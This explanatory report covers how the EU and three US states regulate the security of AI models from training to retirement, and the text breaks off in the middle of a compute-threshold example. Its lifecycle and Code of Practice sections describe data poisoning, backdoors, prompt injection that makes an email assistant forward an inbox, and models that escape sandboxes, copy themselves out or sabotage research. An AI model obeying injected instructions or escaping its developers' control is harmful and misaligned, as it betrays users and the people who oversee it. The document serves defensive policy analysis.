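# How governments regulate the security of AI models in development, testing and production

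## What does it mean to secure an AI model, from training to retirement?

AI model security is the protection of AI models against theft, tampering, sabotage and misuse, from the first training run until the developer deletes the last copy. It borrows most of its methods from ordinary computer security and shares its aims of confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the files), integrity (nobody alters them unnoticed) and availability (the service keeps running). A leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to make, yet the finished product is a set of files. Companies have always had a commercial reason to protect those files. The public has a reason too if the most capable models bear on national security, as *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) argued. That study, by the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gave the field much of its vocabulary.

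### What there is to protect

An AI model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, software runs huge amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjusts the weights step by step to improve its answers. The weights of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time, fill terabytes of storage.

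The assets around the weights include the training data, which developers often scrape from public sources or buy, and the code that trains and runs the model. They also include the architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, and algorithmic know-how, the methods that make one developer's models better or cheaper than another's. The last asset is the serving system, which consists of the computers that run the model, the interface customers use to reach it, and the filters that screen questions and answers. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, draws the line between a model and a system here, defining a system as a model built into a particular application. One model can be part of many systems with different risks.

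Weights get most of the attention because they are the product of everything else that goes into a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. A thief also needs the architecture, but may be able to work it out from the weights.

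Thieves can steal the know-how behind a model as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method helps only those with the computing power, data and engineers to use it. For a thief who has all that, the method may be worth more, since it improves every later model as well. It is also harder to guard, because someone can reveal it in casual conversation, whereas stealing weights means moving terabytes out of a network, which is conspicuous.

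A developer cannot recall or switch off a stolen copy of a model, because the thief can duplicate it and run it on private machines without ever contacting the developer's servers. By 2024, RAND knew of one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Because copies cannot be recalled, there is also little point in guarding individual copies of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, but it still matters whether a downloaded copy is genuine.

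### The lifecycle and its threats

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) gives developers practical guidance on protecting AI systems. Its lifecycle chapter, RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, divides a system's life into design, develop, deploy and operate. Legal rules are easier to compare with a coarser division into development (building the model), testing (evaluating it before or between releases) and production (running it for users), with retirement at the end. The two sets of stages correspond as follows.

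| RAND's stage | What happens | Coarser stage | Main threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer chooses algorithms and gathers data, staff and computing power | Development | Insider theft, social engineering, poisoned data |
| Develop: training and fine-tuning | The model learns, first from bulk data and then from selected examples | Development | Data poisoning, compromised software components |
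| Develop: evaluation | Testers measure abilities and probe for weaknesses | Testing | Tampering with tests, escape from the test environment |
| Deploy | The weights move to the machines that will serve users | Production | Theft of weights, tampering with a deployed copy |
| Operate | Users and other software interact with the model | Production | Prompt injection, distillation, misuse |
| No separate stage | The developer withdraws the model | Retirement | Surviving copies |

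There is a good case for treating evaluation as a separate stage, although RAND files it under "develop". *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes drawing a boundary between stages wherever there is a change in who has access, what they can reach or how they reach it. Testing often changes all three. Outside evaluators may receive access, and testers may work with versions that lack the usual safeguards.

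Data poisoning is the most far-reaching threat during development. An attacker plants material in the training data to teach the model something harmful, such as a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. Because so much data comes from the public web, the attacker may not need to enter the developer's network. Batzolis and colleagues note that insiders who label examples or rank a model's answers can also corrupt the training data. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends checking datasets and code with digital fingerprints and signatures, and its chapter on the develop stage adds monitoring the training run for anomalies. A fingerprint can show that a file has not changed since it was fingerprinted, but a file that was already poisoned will pass. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written with staff of leading developers,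 calls reliable detection of such content an open research problem.

Software components present a similar problem, since training depends on outside code. A compromised library runs inside the training cluster with whatever access the cluster gives it. Staff may also steal for money, yield to threats or fall for a deceptive email. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) cited a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents on chip design.

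During testing, an attacker may alter the test data or the model's code so that a flawed model passes. The model itself can also be a threat. Evaluators normally run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where many tests let it write code and issue commands. If the isolation is flawed, the model may reach systems that testers didn't mean to expose. Thiergart and colleagues class a model that tries to copy itself out or sabotage research as a form of insider threat. They argue that many defences against foreign spies would also help against such a model, but their first draft contains no measures specific to misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend.

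Once a model goes into production, its weights may sit on many machines, some of them on a customer's premises. An intruder with write access can tamper with one copy without changing the original. Compression, which developers use to make models cheaper to run, gives attackers another opportunity. According to Batzolis and colleagues, a model may look harmless at full numerical precision and behave differently once compressed. They add that many models circulate without a cryptographic signature, so recipients cannot verify what they received.

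Other attacks work through ordinary use of the model. In distillation, someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains another model on them, which can copy the first model's abilities without access to its weights. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads. For example, an assistant that summarises email might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox, and then forward it. The main defences against such attacks in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* are filtering inputs and monitoring how people and programs use the model.

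Retirement gets the least attention. RAND lists decommissioning among its controls, under design and operate, but doesn't treat it as a separate stage. The US Defense Department's *AI Cybersecurity RM Tailoring Guide* does, while most of the lifecycle frameworks that Batzolis and colleagues compared leave it out. Yet retired weights work as well as they did in service. RAND's 2024 list of attack routes includes extra, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a withdrawn model left on a forgotten server is one such copy.

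### Five levels of security

For the 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 ways to steal a model's weights, in nine categories. They range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, eavesdropping, armed break-in and military takeover. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker. They judged that eight methods were not feasible for the three weaker classes but were feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that considers only criminals could overlook them.

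Each class of attacker has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the original definitions, including the people, time and money that each class can devote to one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the operation | Example of a measure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
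| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have fewer resources but more access | Staff reach weights only through a restricted interface |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave |
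| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative, and the required number of independent layers of defence doubles from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Even SL5 is defined only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

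The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but split on the higher levels. Some believed that SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, others that no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. They also disagreed about how many employees should have access to weights, with some insisting on the low tens. The scale covers only part of AI security. RAND looked at the theft, copying or mimicry of weights and set aside data poisoning, most prompt injection and the misuse of legitimate access, so a developer at SL4 could still train a model on poisoned data.

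The public evidence on how far up the scale the leading developers are consists largely of outside estimates. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on SL5, stressed that companies do not publish this information, but guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some well below. About a year later the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated them "broadly equivalent" to SL3. It credits Anthropic with some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run and limiting the rate at which data can leave its network, although Anthropic enforces that limit in the network and SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

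Together, the two estimates suggest modest progress, to a level that should stop criminals and disgruntled employees but not the routine work of a major intelligence agency. Even that may overstate the companies' security. According to the same essay, unauthorised users reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model in April 2026 through a contractor's access, which is hardly a state-level operation. They reportedly gained use of the model, but not its weights.

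Nobody appears to claim to have reached SL5. Nevo, who led the 2024 study, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. The Institute for Security and Technology writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before SL5 exists. Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, and began their draft with measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in protections.

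### Theft and misuse

Securing an AI model means protecting it from attackers who want to steal or alter it. Preventing users from doing harm with the model is a separate job, because a person with an ordinary account can ask for help with, say, a cyberattack without breaking into anything. Companies separate the two jobs. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists "Security" (theft, sabotage and manipulation of models) apart from "Safeguards" (dangerous use), and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one standard for deployment and another for security.

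The two jobs are connected because a thief who steals the weights can escape many protections against misuse. Some of these protections are separate programs that check requests and answers on the developer's servers, so they are not part of the stolen weights. According to a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Fable 5, which is on general release, has the same weights as Mythos 5 but broader filters. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation because of its hacking ability. Other protections are trained into the weights, but Thiergart notes that a thief can remove them with further training. *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that developers also commonly keep "helpful-only" versions, without model-level safeguards, for research and safety tests, and a thief who took one of these would not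 need to retrain it. A rule that requires strong filters on a public product therefore depends on a second rule, or on the developer's own prudence, to prevent theft of the weights.

### The kinds of rule

Governments and other bodies can demand such protections in several ways, which differ mainly in who must comply. A statute is a law passed by a legislature that binds everyone within its scope, usually under threat of a fine. Examples include the European Union's AI Act and recent American state laws. A code of practice sets out concrete steps for meeting a statute's broad duties. The EU's code for general-purpose models is voluntary, but signing it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act.

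A technical standard sets out detailed requirements against which an organisation can measure itself. Some standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, come with formal certification. Standards are optional until a law or a contract makes them compulsory. The US president uses executive orders to instruct federal agencies. These orders affect private companies mostly through what the agencies then do, and a later president can revoke them. Guidance is advice, but official guidance can carry weight because courts, insurers and customers may use it to judge whether an organisation took reasonable care. RAND's security levels have no legal force, and RAND states that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Even so, the blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy names SL4 in its recommendations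 for the whole industry.

The same technical measure can appear in any of these instruments. Another RAND study describes four possible regimes for AI security: standards that a government enforces on high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers to supply federal agencies, an industry consortium that certifies its members, and self-regulation with closer official cooperation. A cap on outgoing data, for example, could feature in all four, but who inspects it and the consequences of failure would differ.

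Rules also differ in which part of the lifecycle they cover. Batzolis and colleagues mapped the AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and the main American risk-management framework onto 32 lifecycle stages. Provisions that generate evidence, such as logs and reports, cluster around distribution and use, where regulators can see a system. Developers make the choices with the largest consequences, about data and how to shape the model's behaviour, earlier and in private. The mapping relies on the researchers' own sorting of provisions and covers only three frameworks, so it is a hypothesis to check against the laws themselves. If it is right, regulators see least of the stages where damage is hardest to undo, since later controls can seldom repair a model that someone corrupted in training.

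## What does European Union law require of model developers?

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, contains two security duties. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, to withstand attacks that would change how they behave. Article 55(1)(d) requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the machines that hold them. A company can have both duties if it develops one of these models and sells a high-risk product built on it.

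In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time, through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Omnibus postponed Article 15 by 16 months for stand-alone systems and by a year for those built into regulated products, but did not change Article 55.

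| Rule | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(d) | General-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 (the Commission can enforce it since 2 August 2026) |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, in full | Software and hardware products | 11 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

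### Article 15 and the attacks it lists

EU law classifies AI systems as high-risk based on their use, not their power. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups of high-risk systems: stand-alone systems used in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and systems embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates.

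The article deals with accidents and attacks separately. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Paragraph 5 turns to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a weakness to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. It lists five things that developers must guard against, where appropriate:

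- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with a pre-trained component that the developer then builds in;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which the article does not define, but which would include coaxing private training data out of a model;
- model flaws, a catch-all for weaknesses in the model itself.

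The developer's measures should aim to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of these problems. The article does not name prompt injection, although an example of it, an email with hidden instructions, is arguably an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake.

Theft of weights fits this wording badly, because copying a model changes nothing about its use, outputs or performance. Article 15 would cover theft only if it counted as a "confidentiality attack". An employee who abuses legitimate access also fits the wording poorly, being neither unauthorised nor obviously a third party. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as requiring resilience against disruptions to performance, and reports shortcomings in the wording of Articles 15 and 55. Article 15 mainly protects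 people who depend on a system's answers, such as a job applicant whose ranking someone has manipulated.

Article 15 will not apply to many systems for years. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a stand-alone system that reaches the EU market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and never substantially modified could therefore remain exempt indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

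### A standard that is running late

One reason for the delay is that developers did not yet have the technical standards they were supposed to follow. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attribute a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late standards and slow preparations by national authorities. Under the AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard (one that the Commission requested, and whose reference the Official Journal has published) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without one, each developer has to work out for itself what "appropriate" cybersecurity means, and can't be sure that the regulator will agree.

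The standard for Article 15(5) is still a draft. *prEN 18282* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, went out for public comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months behind schedule. The German standards institute, DIN (2026), took comments until 15 July. The catalogue entry gives 12 January 2027 as the forecast publication date.

The draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the article's five items, with a further clause on generative models. It also requires tests, including attempts to poison the system and to extract confidential information from it, and the developer must document the results. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the developer may use another and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves the ordinary security of servers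 and networks to other standards, so a company could comply fully and still have its model stolen through an unpatched server.

The forecast date looks achievable, since CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards may skip the usual final vote if the comment round goes well. After publication, the Official Journal must also cite the standard before it is usable. As a rough guide, CEN and CENELEC were about to open the comment round for a related standard on quality management in late October 2025, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) dates the announcement of its citation to 19 October 2026. At the same pace, the cybersecurity standard would be usable around the middle of 2027, about half a year before the first Article 15 deadline.

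### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law that requires manufacturers to design software and hardware securely and fix vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. It governs products on the EU market, so it applies to an AI model mainly as a component of a product that a company sells. The first standard supporting the Act came out on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission notice *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

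The Omnibus, officially *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026), connects the two laws through a new Article 42(3), which covers high-risk AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act. A system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that Act is treated as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but not the accuracy and robustness requirements. The provision does not change Article 55, so a frontier developer cannot use it to show that its weights are secure.

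### Article 55 and the most capable models

A single clause of the Act requires the provider of a frontier model (whoever places it on the market) to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. The clause does not define "adequate". The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that this duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside a product.

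The AI Act's security requirements apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be affected. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update it so that the rules stay focused on the most advanced models.

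It is less clear when in a model's life the statutory duty begins. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which could describe any model still in training. However, *Recital 115*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says that providers should protect the model along its whole lifecycle "if appropriate". A recital helps to interpret a law but is not binding. A developer that keeps a powerful model for internal use could therefore argue that Article 55 does not yet apply to it.

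Under Article 55(2), developers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists, and then on the standard. They may instead convince the Commission that they have "alternative adequate means" of complying. The draft standard prEN 18282 supports Article 15, so it does not fill this role. For now, the code is the only detailed official account of what adequate security for a frontier model involves.

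### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code's chapter on safety and security. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Commission can still disagree with a signatory about whether it complies. Since the Omnibus, the Commission must also publish its own assessment of whether the Code is adequate.

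Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code. The Commission's list of August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta announced that it would not sign. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its practices match the Code. Article 55 still binds Meta, which has to prove adequate security in some other way for any model that the article covers.

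### Commitment 6: choosing whom to stop

The Code's security rules are in Commitment 6 and Appendix 4, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. Signatories promise to protect their models adequately against unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft throughout the entire lifecycle, including development before release. For signatories, this largely settles the doubt about when the duty begins.

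A signatory first writes a Security Goal specifying the attackers its protections are meant to stop. These must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", in light of what the company's models can do now and what it expects them to do.

The rest of a developer's security obligations depend on which attackers it plans for, and the Code sets no explicit level. On RAND's five-level scale, the two compulsory classes of attacker correspond roughly to SL3, which covers crime syndicates and insiders. A developer must plan for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them to target it. A company with a leading model would struggle to claim that it expects no interest from such services, but the Code lets the company decide whether to expect them and how capable an attacker to plan for.

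### What signatories have to do

Appendix 4 lists the measures in five groups. Each entry pairs an objective, such as preventing unauthorised copying, with a specific way of achieving it.

The Code's general security measures would suit any careful company. They include multi-factor login, strong passwords, email filters against phishing, rules on USB sticks and other removable media, and regular software updates. Wireless networks need the same protection as wired ones, and guests need a separate network. The Code also calls for a "zero trust" design, in which a computer gets no special privileges merely for being inside the company's network.

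The second group of requirements protects unreleased weights, meaning weights that the developer has not made available for public download, even if the public can use the model through a website. The developer must keep a secure register of every device and location that holds a copy, which also helps it keep track of retired models on servers that might otherwise be forgotten. The developer must also have an alert that goes off when someone copies weights to a device it does not manage.

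Developers must encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, with at least 256-bit security. For a well-designed cipher, that means about 10^77 possible keys, far too many to try. They must store the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to keep them from being copied. A computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, so the Code allows decryption only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The Code also requires, "as appropriate", confidential computing, a technique in which the processor seals off the data it is working on, even from the machine's administrators. Only necessary staff may enter the data centres, and developers must regularly inspect the sites for intruders and unknown devices.

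**Interfaces.** Some staff and software need access to the weights to do their work, and the weights could leak through any of these access routes. The developer must explicitly authorise every person and program with access, and must review the list at least every six months. Security staff must examine the software that handles the weights, or the developer must run automated checks as strict as any it uses for other sensitive code. The developer must also harden the interfaces, for example by limiting how fast data can leave. At 10 megabytes per second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take more than two days, which gives the security team time to notice. The developer must limit the number of people who can bypass the hardened interfaces, but the Code gives no figure.

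The developer must run background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably gain, access to the model's weights, and must train staff to recognise and report insider threats. The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, since it might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage the company's work. To guard against this, the Code prescribes a sandbox around the model.

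This group also contains the only measure in Appendix 4 against data poisoning, which is to check training data "for indications of tampering". That is very little for such a serious threat, and the measure is oddly placed, because outsiders can poison data too.

**Assurance.** The last group of measures is for checking whether the others work. It includes frequent red-teaming, in which friendly experts try to break in, and rewards for outsiders who find flaws in public-facing systems. The company must periodically test the integrity of its personnel and give third parties a secure channel for reporting problems. It must also run monitoring tools on all networks and devices and have a security team act on the alerts. Regular reviews by independent outsiders are required only "if internal expertise is inadequate".

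### Substitutes, exemptions and the end of the duty

Signatories may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for instance because their computer systems are built differently. They must explain the replacement in the Model Report they give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They may also phase in the protections as a model becomes more capable.

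Commitment 6 applies until the developer publishes the weights for download or securely deletes them. A developer that withdraws a model from sale but keeps an archived copy must keep protecting that copy.

The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can already download. This is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker model. However, the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that open models are narrowing the gap with the frontier, so each strong new open-weight release could exempt more closed models. The Code does not explain how to compare two models when one is better at programming and the other at biology. Article 55 does not contain this exemption, so a developer exempt under the Code must still provide "adequate" security under the statute,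 though it is unclear what would be adequate for a model that few people would want to steal.

### How much the developer decides

The Code gives developers broad discretion. They choose which attackers their Security Goal covers beyond the two compulsory classes, judge whether they have enough expertise to do without outside reviewers, and decide how quickly to phase in protections. The Code calls for encryption, confidential computing, red-teaming and bug bounties only "as appropriate".

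Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria. In an open letter summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, critics complain that the most demanding obligations rest on self-declaration, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it.

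The case for flexibility is that attackers and defences change faster than a negotiated text can. A fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and might force a company to install one that does nothing in its network. The drafters say that equally good or better methods deserve recognition.

This argument is convincing for the choice of measures, because any substitute must meet a stated objective and the developer must justify it to the AI Office. It is weaker for the Security Goal, because a developer that sets the goal too low can meet every objective in Appendix 4 and still be an easy target for a capable state. The AI Office can challenge the goal, but the Code sets no fixed minimum. The Code could have let developers choose their methods while specifying which attackers a model of a given capability must be able to resist.

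### One model from training to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold, and that no open-weight model matches the resulting model. The dates below are invented, but the intervals between them come from the Act and the Code.

| Date | Event | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company approves the training run | Notify the Commission within two weeks, under Article 52(1) |
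| 18 January | The company sends the notification | Complete a Safety and Security Framework, describing how it manages risk, within four weeks |
| 1 March | Training starts and lasts 90 days | Protect the weights under Commitment 6, and run light evaluations at planned points |
| 30 March | The run passes 10^25 operations | No new duty, since the company has already notified the Commission |
| June to August | Testing | Carry out a full risk assessment, and secure any extra access given to evaluators |
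| 1 September | Release | Give the AI Office the Model Report |
| 1 March 2028 | Six months on the market | Update the Model Report, if this is still among the company's most capable models and has changed |
| Later | Retirement | Protect every copy until deletion or publication |

The company has duties before training begins because it already knows from its plan that the run will exceed the threshold. During training, the computers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each checkpoint is a usable model and belongs in the register. The Security Goal must reflect the abilities the company expects the model to have, so the company cannot plan only for amateur attackers because the half-trained model is still weak. But it can delay some of the more expensive protections until the model improves.

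The company may continue development only if it judges the risks, including theft, acceptable. If tests show that the model is unexpectedly good at hacking, for example, the existing protections may no longer be enough. The company would then have to strengthen them and repeat the assessment, or withhold the model.

The regulator sees the details when the model is released. The Model Report must describe the Security Goal and all the protections, show how they meet the goal, and explain any substitutes. It must also address how far the protections align with international standards or other guidance, such as RAND's 2024 study, which the Code cites. The AI Office may let a company that acts in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay. In this example, the Office might not see the details of the model's security until six months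 after training began, or slightly later. It would already have the Framework, but that contains only a high-level description.

Article 15 applies if someone uses the model for a high-risk purpose. Suppose a customer builds a recruitment tool on the model and launches it in January 2028, a month after the duty takes effect. The customer must make the tool resist poisoning and manipulated inputs, although it probably never saw the training data. If the model's developer sells the tool itself, it has both duties.

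If a stronger open-weight model appeared during the summer, Commitment 6 would no longer apply to this model under a literal reading of the exemption. The company would still have to carry out the risk assessment, produce the Model Report and do whatever Article 55 itself requires.

### The July 2026 Action Plan

The Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July 2026, when AI models were already useful for hacking. Much of the plan concerns how Europe can defend itself with AI and against attacks that use it, for instance by fixing software flaws faster. A few items concern the security of the models themselves.

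The most substantial measure is an EU evaluation capacity for AI models, planned for 2027, whose work must include cybersecurity. It would test what models can do and how well developers' safeguards work. The European Commission notes that most leading organisations that evaluate models before release are outside the EU, and it wants developers to have a European option. The new body's evaluations would support compliance but would not certify that a model meets the law. The Commission will also propose criteria for outside evaluators under the Code.

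A second item is a "Blueprint for structured access", due in the last quarter of 2026. Some developers offer models with strong hacking abilities only to selected customers, and the Commission complains that European authorities and operators of critical infrastructure often cannot tell how to get access. The Blueprint will suggest criteria for granting access and set out what the EU should do if a developer or a foreign government cuts it off. It is guidance, and the Commission says it will create no new obligations for providers.

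Wider access helps defenders but also creates more ways for unauthorised users to reach a restricted model. Some got into Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor, for example. The Blueprint is therefore supposed to include security criteria for the organisations that receive access. Appendix 4 deals mostly with a developer's own staff, devices and buildings, and barely covers customers who are careless with their login details. Strict criteria could fill that gap, but a developer could ignore them without breaking any rule.

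## What do California, New York and Illinois require?

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish how they protect their models' weights and to follow what they publish. California passed its law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it rewrote a few months later in nearly the same words as California's law. Illinois added the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three laws as sharing one core template.

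California, New York and Illinois let each developer choose its own security measures and then require it to follow them, whereas the EU's Code of Practice lists measures and asks developers to justify any substitutes.

### A promise that binds

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The New York and Illinois laws use the same verbs. The framework covers ten subjects, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, when it brings in outside evaluators, how it responds to incidents and how it secures its model weights.

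The framework's purpose is to control "catastrophic risk". The laws define this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight;
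- a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

These laws treat stolen weights as a danger to the public and do not count a fall in the company's share price as damage.

Developers must review the framework at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A large developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, and the state's attorney general can sue for a penalty. Legal enforcement is the main change from earlier practice. California's legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily. A company that ignored its framework then faced few consequences beyond embarrassment.

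### The clause on weights

All three statutes describe the required security in identical words. California requires a developer's framework to explain how the developer will "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether the threat comes from inside or outside the company. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to practices that "secure unreleased model weights", and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the phrase "unauthorized modification or transfer".

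New York requires developers to explain more than California and Illinois do. In California and Illinois, the framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" the subject, while in New York it "describes in detail how" the developer "handles" it. A statement of principles could count as describing an approach, but a detailed account of how a company handles security should mention actual practices. A company that publishes one framework for all three states would have to meet New York's standard, so that state's wording may matter well beyond its borders.

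The clause covers theft more clearly than Article 15 of the EU's AI Act does, and it expressly includes insiders. But it leaves out several of the threats to a model:

- It doesn't mention unauthorised use, so it would not obviously apply to an incident like the one involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview.
- Data poisoning fits poorly, because the developer itself runs the training that alters the weights.
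- Training methods and other know-how fall outside it altogether.

None of the statutes defines "unreleased". The natural reading matches the EU's Code, which counts weights as unreleased until the public can download them. A developer might argue that a model has been released once it is on sale to the public, but that reading would exempt most of the weights worth stealing.

The clause also sets no standard of protection. It doesn't list specific controls, as the EU's Code does with encryption and a register of copies. It doesn't set a minimum security level, on RAND's scale or any other, or specify whether developers must plan for amateurs or for foreign intelligence services. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer decides which ones.

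California's wording gives no clear ground for rejecting a general description of how a company secures its weights. One company could write that it limits access to staff with a business need and regularly reviews its defences. Another could promise to encrypt every copy of the weights, cap outgoing data at 10 megabytes per second and withstand organised crime. Both would have described their approach, but if each left a server without that cap on outgoing data, only the second would have broken its framework.

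### Who has to comply

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to meet the EU's requirements but none of the three states'. The total includes operations from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification by the developer.

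For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then use another 3 × 10^25 to make it better at programming:

8 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 11 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

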